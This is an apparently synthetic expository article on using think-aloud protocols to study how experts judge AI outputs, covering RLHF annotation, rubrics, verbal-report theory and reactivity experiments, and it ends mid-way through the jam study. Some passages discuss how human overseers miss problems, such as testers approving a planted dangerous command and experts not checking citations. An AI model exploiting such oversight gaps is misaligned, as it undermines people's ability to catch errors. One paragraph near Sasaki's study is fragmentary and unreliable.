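# Think-aloud protocols for studying how experts judge AI outputs

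## What a think-aloud protocol is and why it is applied to people who judge AI

A think-aloud protocol is the transcript of a person voicing their thoughts while they do a task. Psychologists developed the method to study how people solve problems, and software companies later used it to find out where users get stuck. Researchers can also use it with people who judge what an AI system has written, in the hope of learning what the judges look for and what they miss.

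Suppose a hospital pharmacist compares two AI answers about a patient who takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and has just been prescribed the antibiotic clarithromycin. Clarithromycin slows the breakdown of simvastatin, and the excess can destroy muscle tissue. Answer A says to continue both drugs and watch for muscle pain, and it sets out the risks in a neat table. Answer B says, in two plain sentences, to stop the simvastatin while the patient takes the antibiotic. The pharmacist clicks "B is better", and the AI developer receives only that click.

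Now suppose she makes the same comparison with a recorder running, after a request to say whatever goes through her mind. The transcript, also invented, might read:

> Simva and clarithro, okay, no. So A ... nice table ... monitor for muscle pain, no, you don't monitor that, you stop it. B. Stop for the course, yes. Restart when, though? Doesn't say. Hm. Why not just change the antibiotic, azithro would ... neither of them. Okay. B.

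The pharmacist seems to have chosen B because A's advice was unsafe. But B gives no restart date, and she thought of a better plan than either answer offers. She also noticed the table, though her remark doesn't show whether it drew her towards A. The label contains none of this. If another pharmacist had chosen B because it was shorter, the developer would have received the same data.

*The Think Aloud Method* (van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg, 1994) includes transcripts of two psychology students working out a son's age from some facts about his family. One wrote down three equations and solved them. The other guessed that the parents were 30, saw that the son would then be 20, objected that nobody of 30 has a son of 20, and kept adjusting the guess. Both arrived at 16. Anyone who saw only the answers would have had no reason to think that the students had worked differently.

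### Who judges, and in what form

An overseer is a person whose judgement of an AI output is used to accept, correct, score or train the system. The pharmacist is an overseer, and so is a programmer who lets a coding assistant run a command, though he may not think of himself that way. The pharmacist's task is realistic enough, since Ordak, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) tested four AI models on drug interactions and clinical pharmacology in *Evaluation of the Accuracy and Reliability of Responses Generated by Artificial Intelligence*.

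Her click is a pairwise choice. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) describes a more detailed version. Six licensed mental health clinicians saw two anonymous replies side by side for each of 100 patient questions and compared them on seven criteria, including safety, empathy and overall preference.

In other studies, experts score the outputs. For *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians rated AI answers to 30 posts from an online medical forum. They scored criteria such as accuracy, completeness and potential harm from 1 to 5, and marked yes or no for invented facts. Scores can hide as much about a judgment as a choice does, even though they look more informative. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians' satisfaction with 100 answers to real clinical questions did not correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the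 literature cited, and the scores don't show what else influenced it.

A rubric makes the criteria explicit. It is a written list of criteria, often with points, against which a person or another AI model scores an output. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts the items into four kinds: essential ones, whose omission invalidates the answer, then important ones, optional ones and common pitfalls. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual arithmetic, which is a weighted sum:

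r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Each s is the output's score on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. For the pharmacist's question, a rubric might give 5 points for stopping the simvastatin, 3 for saying when to restart it and 1 for being easy to read. Answer A then earns 1 point and answer B earns 6. The rubric has no item for suggesting a different antibiotic because whoever wrote it didn't think of that, but the pharmacist mentioned it while thinking aloud. This is the simplest reason to expect that transcripts could improve rubrics.

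Approving an AI agent's work reveals little about the judgement behind the approval. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands on a computer, and it may have to ask permission first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The 97% rate is equally consistent with careful reading of mostly harmless commands and with clicking by reflex. The company had a research vendor replace one prompt in each test session with a plainly dangerous command, and 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers caught it. Anthropic had an interest in a low figure because it was arguing for an automatic check in place of the prompts, but that interest does not easily explain a figure this low. The experiment could not record what the other testers were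 paying attention to when they clicked.

Many of these judgements then shape the systems themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of fitting a language model to human preferences, people compare or score a sample of outputs. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgements. The reward model then scores far more outputs than people could read, and the developer uses those scores to train the language model. If people tend to choose outputs with neat tables, the reward model can learn to favour neat tables without anyone having written down that preference. Shan and Shao object that a single reward score is opaque in this way, and they consider readability one of the main advantages of rubrics.

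Developers also must choose which criteria annotators should consider and whether they answer with a yes or no, a ranking or free text. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), technical reports often give only some of the reasons for these choices, or none.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) raises the more basic doubt that people often answer without having an opinion, or form a preference on the spot from cues in the question. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This is a reason for asking annotators to think aloud, since a transcript might show someone making up a preference. However, a transcript can't reveal a settled criterion if the person doesn't have one.

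### What it is not

The description "people say what they are thinking" covers many procedures that have little in common. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) complained that psychologists were grouping several of them together as "introspection" and rejecting them all. These procedures are still confused with one another, and language models have added to the confusion.

Written justifications are the easiest to mistake for a protocol, because AI evaluations already collect them. For *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, experts marked individual steps in AI solutions as correct or incorrect and then wrote a reason for each of the 1,042 "incorrect" labels. Such reasons are useful for checking a label, but the expert writes them after reaching a verdict, for a reader who may disagree. The pharmacist would probably write, correctly, "A misses a contraindication",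 and leave out the table, the restart date and the other antibiotic. Ericsson and Simon cite a creativity test from 1972 in which spoken and written answers differed markedly in number and character, and in which writing was associated with evaluation and censorship. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) notes that scientists value writing because it lets them criticise and refine their thoughts, but this refinement also makes the written result a poor record of the thinking that came before it.

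A think-aloud protocol is a concurrent report, in which people say what they are thinking while they work on a task. An interview after the task yields a retrospective report. Van Someren and colleagues warn that people looking back tend to make their thinking tidier than it was, and that they are most likely to leave out odd or fruitless steps. They suggest that architects asked how they design may describe the formal methods they were taught instead of what they do at the drawing board. However, an interview afterward doesn't disturb the task, and van Someren and colleagues recommend holding one right after a think-aloud session to ask about pauses and puzzling remarks.

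What the researcher asks for matters as well as when they ask. Güss (2018), in *What Is Going Through Your Mind?*, contrasts the instruction to "keep talking" with a request like "Tell me why you did this." The latter calls for an explanation, which the person may have to construct, so it falls outside the method even if the researcher makes the request during the task.

Classical introspection asked more of people than thinking aloud does. Wilhelm Wundt, one of the founders of experimental psychology, had people turn their attention inward and describe their mental processes in detail. Later introspectionists encouraged complete and coherent accounts, sometimes in psychological vocabulary, so the people being studied did part of the analysis. When people think aloud, they keep their attention on the task and leave the analysis to the researcher. Ericsson and Simon recommend warming people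 up with a multiplication problem such as 24 times 36, which produces fragments like "carry the 2", "fourteen" and "one forty four". These fragments are intermediate results rather than a description of how multiplication works, and Ericsson and Simon's theory of which thoughts people can say aloud starts from fragments like these.

People sometimes describe the reasoning text that AI models write before they answer as the model thinking aloud. That text comes from the system being judged, whereas a think-aloud protocol in this field comes from the person overseeing it. Whether the model's text reflects the computation behind its answer is a separate problem with its own methods.

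In one comparison, think-aloud utterances written by a language model read differently from those of real students. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, took 630 utterances from ten students who had thought aloud while solving chemistry problems. They prompted GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the next utterance. Where a student had said just "Two atoms", the model's output introduced a step-by-step approach and then reconstructed the whole problem. Its versions were longer, more coherent and less varied than the students' own. Experts' protocols tend to be more orderly than learners', so the contrast might be smaller with a pharmacist. Still, the result is a reason for caution about asking a model to write the protocol an expert would have produced.

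### How the method rose, fell and came back

Otto Selz used thinking aloud to study creative reasoning in the 1930s, and in the 1940s Adriaan de Groot gave strong chess players unfamiliar positions and had them talk while they chose a move. Such work remained marginal under behaviourism, which held that scientific psychology should study only observable behaviour. Behaviourism's influence had faded by the time Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made protocols central to the study of problem solving and used them to build the General Problem Solver, an early computer model of human reasoning. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot report what influenced them. Ericsson and Simon replied in part to this in a 1980 article, arguing that verbal reports are data like any other, provided that researchers have a theory of how people produce them. Clayton Lewis introduced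 the method to usability testing at IBM in the early 1980s, and it is still used in that field. Builders of expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's skill, also adopted it, because specialists often could not say how they worked when asked directly. That is probably the nearest precedent for using transcripts to write rubrics. In cognitive psychology the method declined, largely because transcribing and coding the recordings took so much labour that samples stayed tiny. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, show that much of this labour can now be automated. They recorded 640 people playing an arithmetic game and transcribed the speech automatically, and a language model then coded the transcripts in under two hours for $74, against an estimated 816 hours by hand.

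### What the evidence has to answer

Cheap transcripts are useful only if they contain what AI developers need. One question is whether experts' talk reveals the criteria they use. A stated criterion is a standard that an expert mentions when judging. A used criterion is a feature of the output that affects the judgement, whether or not the expert mentions it. The invented pharmacist says that one must stop the drug, and she very likely uses that criterion too. The transcript doesn't show whether the table affects her judgement. To find out, someone would have to show her the same advice with and without a table and see whether her choices change.

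Even when think-aloud transcripts reveal an expert's real criteria, they may not improve rubrics or reward models. The rubric may already contain a given criterion, or the criterion may apply to only one case. Researchers can test whether the transcripts help by using them to build a rubric or reward model and checking whether it produces better judgments of new outputs than one built without them.

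Watching experts at work can show where overseers might be fooled, because it reveals what they don't check. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), all ten experts checked an AI system's answers against the scientific papers in question, but only one set out to check whether the citations were correct. The others came across wrong citations by accident. Thinking aloud may help less when an overseer is completely deceived, because they have no doubts to voice.

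Few studies have recorded experts thinking aloud while judging AI outputs, so much of the evidence on all three questions comes from other tasks, such as solving puzzles, testing software and marking essays. How well that evidence applies to AI outputs depends on how closely those tasks resemble the pharmacist's.

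## Which thoughts can be put into words

A transcript of the pharmacist's talk is useful to a developer only if the pharmacist can put into words the thoughts that decided her choice. Nisbett and Wilson made the best-known case that people often can't in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They argued that people who explain a judgement are mostly working out what would plausibly have caused it, though it feels to them like introspection.

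### The stockings experiment

Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by, in what was presented as a consumer survey, which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone said no.

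Some of these people would have picked the right-hand pair even if position made no difference, so any one of them could have been right to deny its influence. Only someone who counted the whole group's choices could see the pattern. Nisbett and Wilson also conceded that people may have denied the influence to avoid looking foolish. Still, anyone who said their pair was better made than the others was wrong.

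In another experiment, the researchers had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later asked them to name, among other things, a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the average share of intended answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, yet they attributed their answers to other things, saying that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. So people can attend to something without noticing how it affects their answer, and this applies to the pharmacist's "nice table" as well.

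Nisbett and Wilson thought people's explanations of their own judgements came from shared ideas about what causes what. Someone who enjoyed a party says they liked the people there, because that is commonly seen as a reason to enjoy a party. If this is right, an outsider should be able to give the same explanations without having made the judgement. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file and rate how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers then said how each detail had affected their ratings, and other people who had not seen a file guessed how such details would affect their own ratings.

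The average answers of the readers and the outsiders correlated at between 0.77 and 0.99. The readers were very accurate about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence (a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects), but their answers about the other three ratings correlated only weakly or negatively with the true effects (−0.31 to 0.14). The outsiders were about as accurate as the readers on all four ratings. However, each correlation is fragile because it compares averages for only five details, and an average can't show whether a particular reader knew what had influenced her.

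The same account also explains why experts' reports are sometimes accurate. Nisbett and Wilson cite research on clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, whose reports of how much they relied on each factor at least partly matched their judgements. They attribute this to training, since these people could probably have stated the rules before seeing any cases. The pharmacist's remark about stopping simvastatin is probably accurate for the same reason, but a developer could have found that rule in a textbook.

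Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the original *Telling More Than We Can Know* perhaps the most cited article in recent consciousness research and complained that no experimental programme had continued it. They proposed studying "choice blindness", in which people give reasons for choices they did not make. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper, objects that sceptics who rely on the stockings case, where position affected which pair shoppers chose, confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper could know that she felt each pair in turn and settled on the last one without knowing why it appealed to her. If she had been thinking aloud, the recording might have included both steps, but the researchers would still have had to count choices to discover the effect of position.

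### Heeded information and the three levels

Nisbett and Wilson conceded that people know what they are attending to, along with their sensations, emotions, evaluations and plans, and that people can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon replied in 1980 that their own model predicts people will report exactly these things.

The senses take in far more than a person attends to. In the model, whatever someone is attending to at a given moment is called heeded information. It sits in short-term memory, which holds only a few familiar items at once (Ericsson and Simon wrote "four", with a question mark). New items push out old ones. Some items also reach long-term memory, but assembling and storing each new one there takes roughly eight to ten seconds, so many passing thoughts probably leave little in long-term memory. People can therefore report only what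 they are heeding now or what they manage to retrieve later.

Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head will at some point hold 315, the product of 7 and 45, in short-term memory, and can say so. When the same person adds 3 and 4, they just get 7. The process that produced the answer never passes through short-term memory, so they can't report it, however honest or observant they are.

Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of speech by how much work comes between the thought and the words. At Level 1, the thought is already in words and the person says it. At Level 2, the thought is in another form, such as an image or a sense of size, and the person has to find words for it. Finding words takes time, and a busy person may not do it, but it shouldn't bring in new thoughts. At Level 3, the person does something further with the thought before speaking.

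Ericsson and Simon's Level 3 includes filtering as well as explaining. They mention experiments in which drivers had to report every traffic hazard they saw, and so had to keep checking whether what they noticed counted as a hazard. An annotator told to "say aloud anything unsafe" has to do the same kind of checking. Although the instruction doesn't ask for reasons, it gives the annotator a second task and may make unsafe passages more noticeable than they would otherwise have been.

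The model implies that a novice may be able to report a step that an expert can't. With enough practice, a skill becomes automatic, and its intermediate steps stop passing through short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which makes it run about ten times faster but hides the intermediate steps. They also cite observations that chess grandmasters and other problem solvers often leave unspoken the information that leads them straight to the right move. The pharmacist's "Simva and clarithro, okay, no" looks like an example. She reaches "no" at once, whereas a student might have talked through how one drug slows the breakdown of the other.

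By 1998 Ericsson and Simon were more optimistic, writing that expert performers have not automated their thinking and that they voice planning, evaluation and reasoning when they think aloud. This view and their earlier one can both be true if the difference lies in the task. De Groot's chess players faced unfamiliar positions, which gave them plenty to work out. A pharmacist may say only "no" to a textbook drug interaction, but she should have more to say about a patient with failing kidneys and eleven prescriptions. A developer who records experts only on easy comparisons could wrongly conclude that they have few criteria.

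### The argument and its weak points

Ericsson and Simon's defence of thinking aloud comes down to three premises:

1. People who think aloud properly express only heeded information.
2. Expressing it does not change how they do the task, although it may slow them down.
3. False reports arise mainly when someone asks for information that the person never heeded, so that the person has to infer it.

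If all three hold, the stockings experiment is a good reason not to ask people what caused their choices, but it doesn't cast doubt on recordings of them thinking aloud.

To support the idea that speech expresses what people are attending to, Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell. Participants stated the rule they were following before placing each card, and on all but 11 of 34,408 trials they put the card where their rule implied. But the task was about as simple as a judgement can be, and the experimenters had asked for a rule.

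*Recipient Orientation in Verbal Report Protocols* (Sasaki, 2003) describes a study in which Hauser, a language researcher, had learners think aloud while studying examples of how a language uses articles (words like "the"). None of the learners mentioned articles while thinking aloud, but four reported afterwards that they had been looking for rules, and those four had improved more than the others. Hauser suggested that people choose what to report, in which case every report involves filtering and belongs at Level 3.

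That reading of Ericsson and Simon's model seems too strong to me, because leaving thoughts out under pressure is different from checking each one against a standard.

 That defence saves the premise, which is about what people do say, but it doesn't recover the rule-hunting that they left out.

The claim that speaking doesn't change how people do a task had decent support in 1980. In an experiment by Karpf, 40 people thought aloud while learning to tell pairs of letters apart, and 20 worked in silence. The two groups solved equally many problems, although the talkers took about 50% longer. A meta-analysis has since tested the claim on many more experiments. However, Ericsson and Simon also use changes in performance to infer what kind of thinking a task involves. If talking disrupts a task, they can conclude that the task wasn't suited to Level 1 or Level 2 speech, so no result could count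 against them. Predicting in advance which tasks talking will disrupt avoids this problem. Russo, Johnson and Stephens did so in 1989 with four tasks, and as Sasaki recounts, talking changed accuracy in two of them, but not the two that the model had predicted.

Ericsson and Simon had three complaints about the studies of false reports that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed. The researchers often asked questions that people could answer without consulting their memory, such as why they supposed they had taken more electric shock than average. They asked for things that could not have been in memory, such as how someone would have reacted under other conditions. And they often asked too late. The complaint about delay doesn't apply to the stocking study, because the interviewers asked as soon as people announced a choice. The complaint about content fits much better, since a shopper who is feeling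 the fabric has no reason to think about how table position affects shoppers.

Both sides also cited an older experiment by Norman Maier as support. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Most soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum, but fewer than a third said, even after persistent questioning, that the swinging cord had helped. Nisbett and Wilson stress that people who had also seen a useless hint credited that one. Ericsson and Simon stress that everyone who described reaching the solution in several steps mentioned the real hint, and that only people who reached it in a single step left the hint out. These findings are compatible, because people may report the steps they went through and still judge poorly which one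 mattered.

Ericsson and Simon admit that the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review contain little information about what people were paying attention to, so one can only speculate about it. Their reply shows that the failures are consistent with their model, but not that concurrent reports from the same people would have been accurate.

### Whether anyone talks to nobody

All of this assumes that a person can voice a thought without telling it to someone. Peter Smagorinsky of the University of Georgia questioned this in an article summarised in the *Abstracts* of *Mind, Culture, and Activity* (1998). Drawing on the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, he treats speech as a tool that can change a person's thinking, and he asks what social role it plays in an experiment. Sasaki connects his view with the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin's idea that every utterance is directed to someone, even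 someone absent or imaginary. One of Smagorinsky's participants, a writer called Doug, carried a tape recorder and thought aloud into it with no researcher present. He still frequently addressed the researcher, and he talked about himself differently than he did with his peers.

Sasaki's study is unusually close to the work of an annotator. Eight Japanese graduate students thought aloud while rating the appropriateness of English refusals from 0 to 7, with two refusals for each situation. Sasaki found that they directed their talk to a listener and were selective about what they reported. She inferred that they might have spoken differently to a different listener, but this remains a suggestion because the study had only eight participants and did not compare listeners. The possibility is worrying for AI evaluation because a pharmacist who knows that the developer will hear the recording,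 and may hire her again, has a reason to sound thorough.

In *Thinking aloud*, Boren and Ramey (2000) raised a similar objection based on usability testing. They noticed that testers cite Ericsson and Simon but don't follow their method, and explored an alternative that treats thinking aloud as communication. It gives the researcher more room to respond as a listener would, for example with an occasional "mm-hmm".

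In their 1998 answer to Smagorinsky, Ericsson and Simon argued against him using Vygotsky's distinction between inner speech, which is disconnected and incomplete, and speech that a person has reworked so that others can follow it. They wrote that people who think aloud properly mostly produce fragments and rarely correct their slips, so they don't seem to be monitoring what they say for a listener. They agreed with Smagorinsky that explaining one's thoughts to someone changes them, but said that his examples of speech altering thought came from people who were describing and explaining, which is Level 3. They also accepted that thinking is social in another sense, because people learn their language and methods from others.

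This is a good answer to the claim that all speech must distort thought, but a weaker defence of actual recordings, because people often start explaining without being asked, as Doug did. It can still help researchers spot explanations in a recording. "Restart when, though? Doesn't say" sounds like someone working, while "As a pharmacist, I would always want to consider the restart date" sounds like someone talking to the developer, so a researcher should be slower to treat the second remark as a record of how she reached her choice.

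### Why "explain your choice" asks for something else

Suppose one of the answers the pharmacist is judging mentions that the patient takes 80 mg of simvastatin a day, and she mutters "this dose looks high". If she was already saying this to herself, it is Level 1 speech. If the number struck her as too big and she then found words for it, it is Level 2. A researcher usually can't tell which it is, but the difference hardly matters because neither level requires her to think anything new.

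"Tell me why B is better" is a different request. She has to go back over both answers, pick out differences that would count as reasons, and order them so the questioner can follow. She may also have to invent the premise, because in her transcript she never found B better in any positive sense. She ruled out A, wished for a third option, and settled for B. When asked why B is better, she will look for merits in it and probably find some. An annotation form with a box labelled "explain your choice" requires the same work, so it falls under Level 3 in Ericsson and Simon's classification.

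Their 1980 review contains evidence that such requests change what people do. Gagné and Smith gave people the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. Those who had to state a reason for every move needed fewer moves and did better on a harder version afterwards. Wilder and Harvey repeated the experiment with a group who gave their reasons silently, and this group improved just as much. Having to find reasons helped people, whether or not they said them aloud.

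An unpublished study by Baranowski is closer to expert judgement of AI outputs. Clinical psychologists made two series of judgements from patient profiles. During the second series, some had to talk while they worked, and an experimenter asked for more explanation wherever a profile seemed to need it. A statistical model of how each psychologist weighed the information in the first series predicted the second series less well for those who explained than for those who worked as before. Explaining apparently changed how they weighed the information, and it made them two to three times slower. If the same happens to annotators, a reward model trained on choices they explained would learn from people who were weighing information slightly differently than they usually do.

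Asking for reasons doesn't always have this effect. In experiments by Brehmer, people who had to spell out the rule behind each prediction performed no differently from people who didn't. Ericsson and Simon's explanation is that the first group would have formulated the rule anyway. Likewise, the pharmacist had already thought A was unsafe, so writing that down would probably change nothing. But a developer who reads her explanation can't tell whether she already had that reason or came up with it to fill in the form.

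Asking experts to explain their judgments can also be useful. Ericsson and Simon note that describing and explaining one's thinking mostly improves performance, partly by pushing people towards more orderly methods. A developer who wants the most careful label possible might therefore ask for reasons, but it would be a mistake to treat the answers as a record of how experts judge when nobody asks them to explain.

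### How to ask for a think-aloud protocol

The recommended procedure follows from the model. The researcher tells participants to concentrate on the task and merely voice their thoughts, without describing or explaining them to anyone. For the pharmacist, the instruction might be:

> Please compare these two answers as you would at work. While you do, say whatever goes through your mind, as if you were alone in the room. Don't explain it to me, and don't worry about full sentences. If you go quiet, I'll remind you to keep talking.

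Warm-up tasks come next, such as the mental multiplication described earlier. Ericsson and Simon recommend them because people, especially students, expect to have to explain themselves, and simple problems let them practice talking without explaining. An expert who often teaches or supervises may need more of this practice than others. During the task, the researcher sits behind the participant, out of sight, to show that this is not a conversation.

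The researcher then says as little as possible. According to *Talking About Thinking Aloud*, an interview study of how usability practitioners work, Ericsson and Simon allow only a reminder to "keep talking", because probing questions elicit Level 3 speech. That rules out even friendly questions such as "what do you like about that one?" A question can also act as a hint. Someone who has been asked "is the dose all right?" will look at the dose in the next answer, so the recording will contain a criterion that came from the researcher.

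The researcher can hold questions until the pharmacist has finished the comparison. If the comparison was short, some of what she attended to will still be in her short-term memory, and the researcher can ask her to recall everything she was thinking. The question should be about the pair she has just judged, because asking how she usually works would encourage a textbook answer.

A reply is also weaker evidence the more of it the question supplied. Ericsson and Simon give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether someone used a particular subgoal, X, to solve a problem. A "yes" to "did you use X?" is weak evidence, because the person could say it without remembering anything. Naming X in reply to "did you use any subgoals?" is better evidence, and mentioning X unprompted while describing the work is better still. So if a developer wants to know whether experts check an AI system's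 citations, a pharmacist who mutters "that's not what that trial found" is much better evidence than one who ticks a box to say she checked.

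## Whether speaking changes the judgement

Even if the pharmacist follows the instructions exactly and says only what passes through her mind, her transcript could mislead a developer, because having to speak may change her judgement or how she reaches it. Psychologists call this effect reactivity.

Talking might only slow the pharmacist down. In cases that have a right answer, it might raise or lower her accuracy. It might change her strategy but not her verdict, so that she checks both answers for the dose and then both for interactions, whereas in silence she would have read all of answer A before starting on B. Where there is no right answer, as with tone or helpfulness, talking might make her stricter or change what she prefers.

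A study that measures only one of these effects can easily miss the others. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, mention an experiment by Biehal and Chakravarti in which people who thought aloud made the same choices as people who stayed silent. The experimenters then had everyone think aloud during a second choice, and used those recordings to infer how each group had made the first. The people who had thought aloud the first time had organised that choice more around the products' attributes and less around brands, a difference that comparing only the choices would have missed.

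The main experiments on reactivity used puzzles, jam and police line-ups rather than AI outputs, so applying them to the pharmacist takes some guesswork.

### Four tasks and a silent control

The usual test compares people who think aloud with a control group that does the same task silently. Russo and colleagues ran this test with 24 paid students on four tasks, some chosen to fit Ericsson and Simon's theory and others to challenge it.

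The students unscrambled five-letter anagrams such as GORRI (rigor). They picked the better of two gambles, such as a 32% chance of $6.90 or a 54% chance of $4.30, which requires mental multiplication (the first is worth about $2.21 on average, the second $2.32). They added three three-digit numbers in their heads, column by column from the right, without going back. They also solved Raven's matrices, an intelligence test that involves finding the missing figure in a grid of patterns.

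According to the theory, thinking aloud should not affect how people solve anagrams or choose between gambles, because the thoughts involved are already in words or numbers. It might affect addition, which fills short-term memory with partial sums, and Raven's matrices, which require people to turn shapes into words. Each student did all four tasks, one silently, one while thinking aloud, and two silently with a report after each problem. In each task, students did ten practice problems and then 45 that counted.

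| Task | Did the theory give reason to expect trouble? | Change in accuracy when speaking | Seconds per correct answer, silent and speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anagrams | No | Not significant | 14.2 and 20.4 |
| Gambles | No | +0.20 | 33.8 and 41.2 |
| Addition | Yes | −0.14 | 14.8 and 15.9 |
| Raven's matrices | Yes | Not significant | 35.8 and 38.4 |

Accuracy here is the share of problems solved, so out of every hundred problems of each type, participants who thought aloud got 20 more gambles right and 14 fewer sums. The theory correctly predicted the results for addition and anagrams, but not for the other two tasks. Thinking aloud was slower on every task, though the difference was significant only for anagrams and gambles.

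Each of these comparisons is between six students who spoke and six others who didn't. Each group solved 270 problems, and the analysis allowed for some students being better than others overall, but a few students who were especially good at multiplication could still have affected the gambles result. Russo and colleagues wanted a replication before anyone drew firm conclusions.

Russo and colleagues also offered explanations, which they called speculative. Multiplying probabilities by payoffs is tedious, and people who work unobserved tend to take shortcuts. Someone who knows that a researcher will hear their mistakes may do the sums properly, and the people who thought aloud were slower and more accurate on the gambles. They cite an experiment by Tetlock and Kim in which people who had to answer publicly for their predictions of someone's personality thought in more complex ways and predicted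 better than people who stayed anonymous. In the addition task, by contrast, speech probably competed with the partial sums for room in short-term memory.

The gambles explanation is the more worrying one for AI evaluation. Comparing two long answers line by line is also tedious, and an annotator paid by the item has an incentive to skim. If she stops skimming when she is recorded, the transcript will show the developer careful reading, even though the developer's labels came from people who skimmed.

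Asking for the report afterwards doesn't avoid this problem, because expecting to give one can change the judgement too. When students in Russo's study worked in silence but knew they would report their thoughts straight after each problem, their accuracy mostly changed in the same direction as when they thought aloud.

The retrospective reports were also poor records. Russo and colleagues collected three kinds. Some students had only their answer in front of them while they recalled their thoughts, some had only the original problem, and some saw the problem with a replay of their own eye movements on top. (The researchers told this last group to explain why they had looked where they did, and later admitted that this was a mistake.)

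Students who recalled their thinking with only their answer as a prompt forgot a great deal. They made 4.6 statements per Raven's problem, against 17.7 from students who thought aloud. In the addition task they reported 82% fewer early steps than the think-aloud group and 30% fewer final ones, so they mostly recalled the end of the sum. Students who saw the addition problem again reported more than the think-aloud group, with 13.3 statements per problem against 10.1. Russo and colleagues suspected that these students were partly redoing the sum and reporting what they must have thought. Some of the extra statements may have been real thoughts that the think-aloud group had no time to voice, since there is no perfect record to check either group against. Still, a researcher who shows the pharmacist both AI answers again and asks what she was thinking is inviting her to judge them a second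 time.

### An average effect of nothing

*Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (2011), a meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best, covers 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who spoke during a task with people who did the same task silently. When people were told only to think aloud, the correlation between speaking and performance was −0.03. The square of that correlation, less than 0.1%, is the share of the variation in performance associated with speaking. The result held for both visual and non-visual tasks. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than silent people, and tasks tended to take longer with every kind of reporting.

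Ericsson was testing his own theory, but the result is hard to attribute to bias, since the same pooling method did find an effect for explaining. This is the best available evidence for telling experts to "keep talking" rather than asking them why.

The average near zero across 94 studies could mean that talking had no effect in any of them, or that gains in some offset losses in others. In Russo's experiment, talking improved accuracy a lot on gambles and reduced it on addition, but averaged over all four tasks, the talkers' accuracy did not differ significantly from the silent students'.

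Macchi, Poli and Caravona (2025), in *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems*, found a more extreme case. They gave each of 120 students one problem and ten minutes to solve it. Half got a drawing of a deer made of five lines and had to move one line so that the deer looked in another direction. People tend to see the answer to such a problem all at once or not at all. The other half had to replace letters with numbers so that a sum came out right, which can be done step by step. On the deer problem, 57% of the students who worked in silence succeeded, compared with 13% of those who talked while working. On the letter problem, 30% succeeded in silence and 80% while talking. Across both problems, the success rates were about 44% in silence and 47% while talking, so the pooled results would appear to show no effect.

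These figures are probably too dramatic to generalize, because there was only one problem of each kind and the talkers had to explain their procedure as well as voice their thoughts. Earlier experiments that Macchi and colleagues review also conflict on whether speaking hurts insight. Still, the difference between the two problems suggests how speaking might affect judgements of AI outputs. Checking a dose calculation is a lot like the letter problem, but noticing that a fluent answer has misread the question from the start may be more like the deer problem, and experts could do worse at it while talking.

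Effects can also differ between people. *How to Gain Eleven IQ Points in Ten Minutes* (2010) describes two experiments in which older adults scored much higher on Raven's matrices when they thought aloud, with gains of 0.73 and 0.92 standard deviations. The 30 people in the second experiment had an average age of 73. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, note that younger people did not gain and that neither group did better on the other tasks, which included mental multiplication. The 2010 researchers thought that speaking might help older people ignore irrelevant information, but their test found no support for this. It is therefore unknown whether a panel of retired physicians would gain in the same way from talking through AI answers.

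The meta-analysis is also limited to performance, which requires a right answer, so it can't show whether talking makes a judge harsher or more inclined to favour short replies. This limit matters more when experts judge AI outputs than when people solve puzzles.

### Jam, courses and bank robbers

The best-known experiments on preferences seem to favour keeping quiet. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained experts had ranked between 1st and 45th. According to the psychologists Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, half the students then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. The experimenter told them this was only to organise their thoughts, and threw the sheets away. The other half wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. A second experimenter, who didn't know which group anyone was in, then collected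 anonymous ratings of the jams from 1 to 9.

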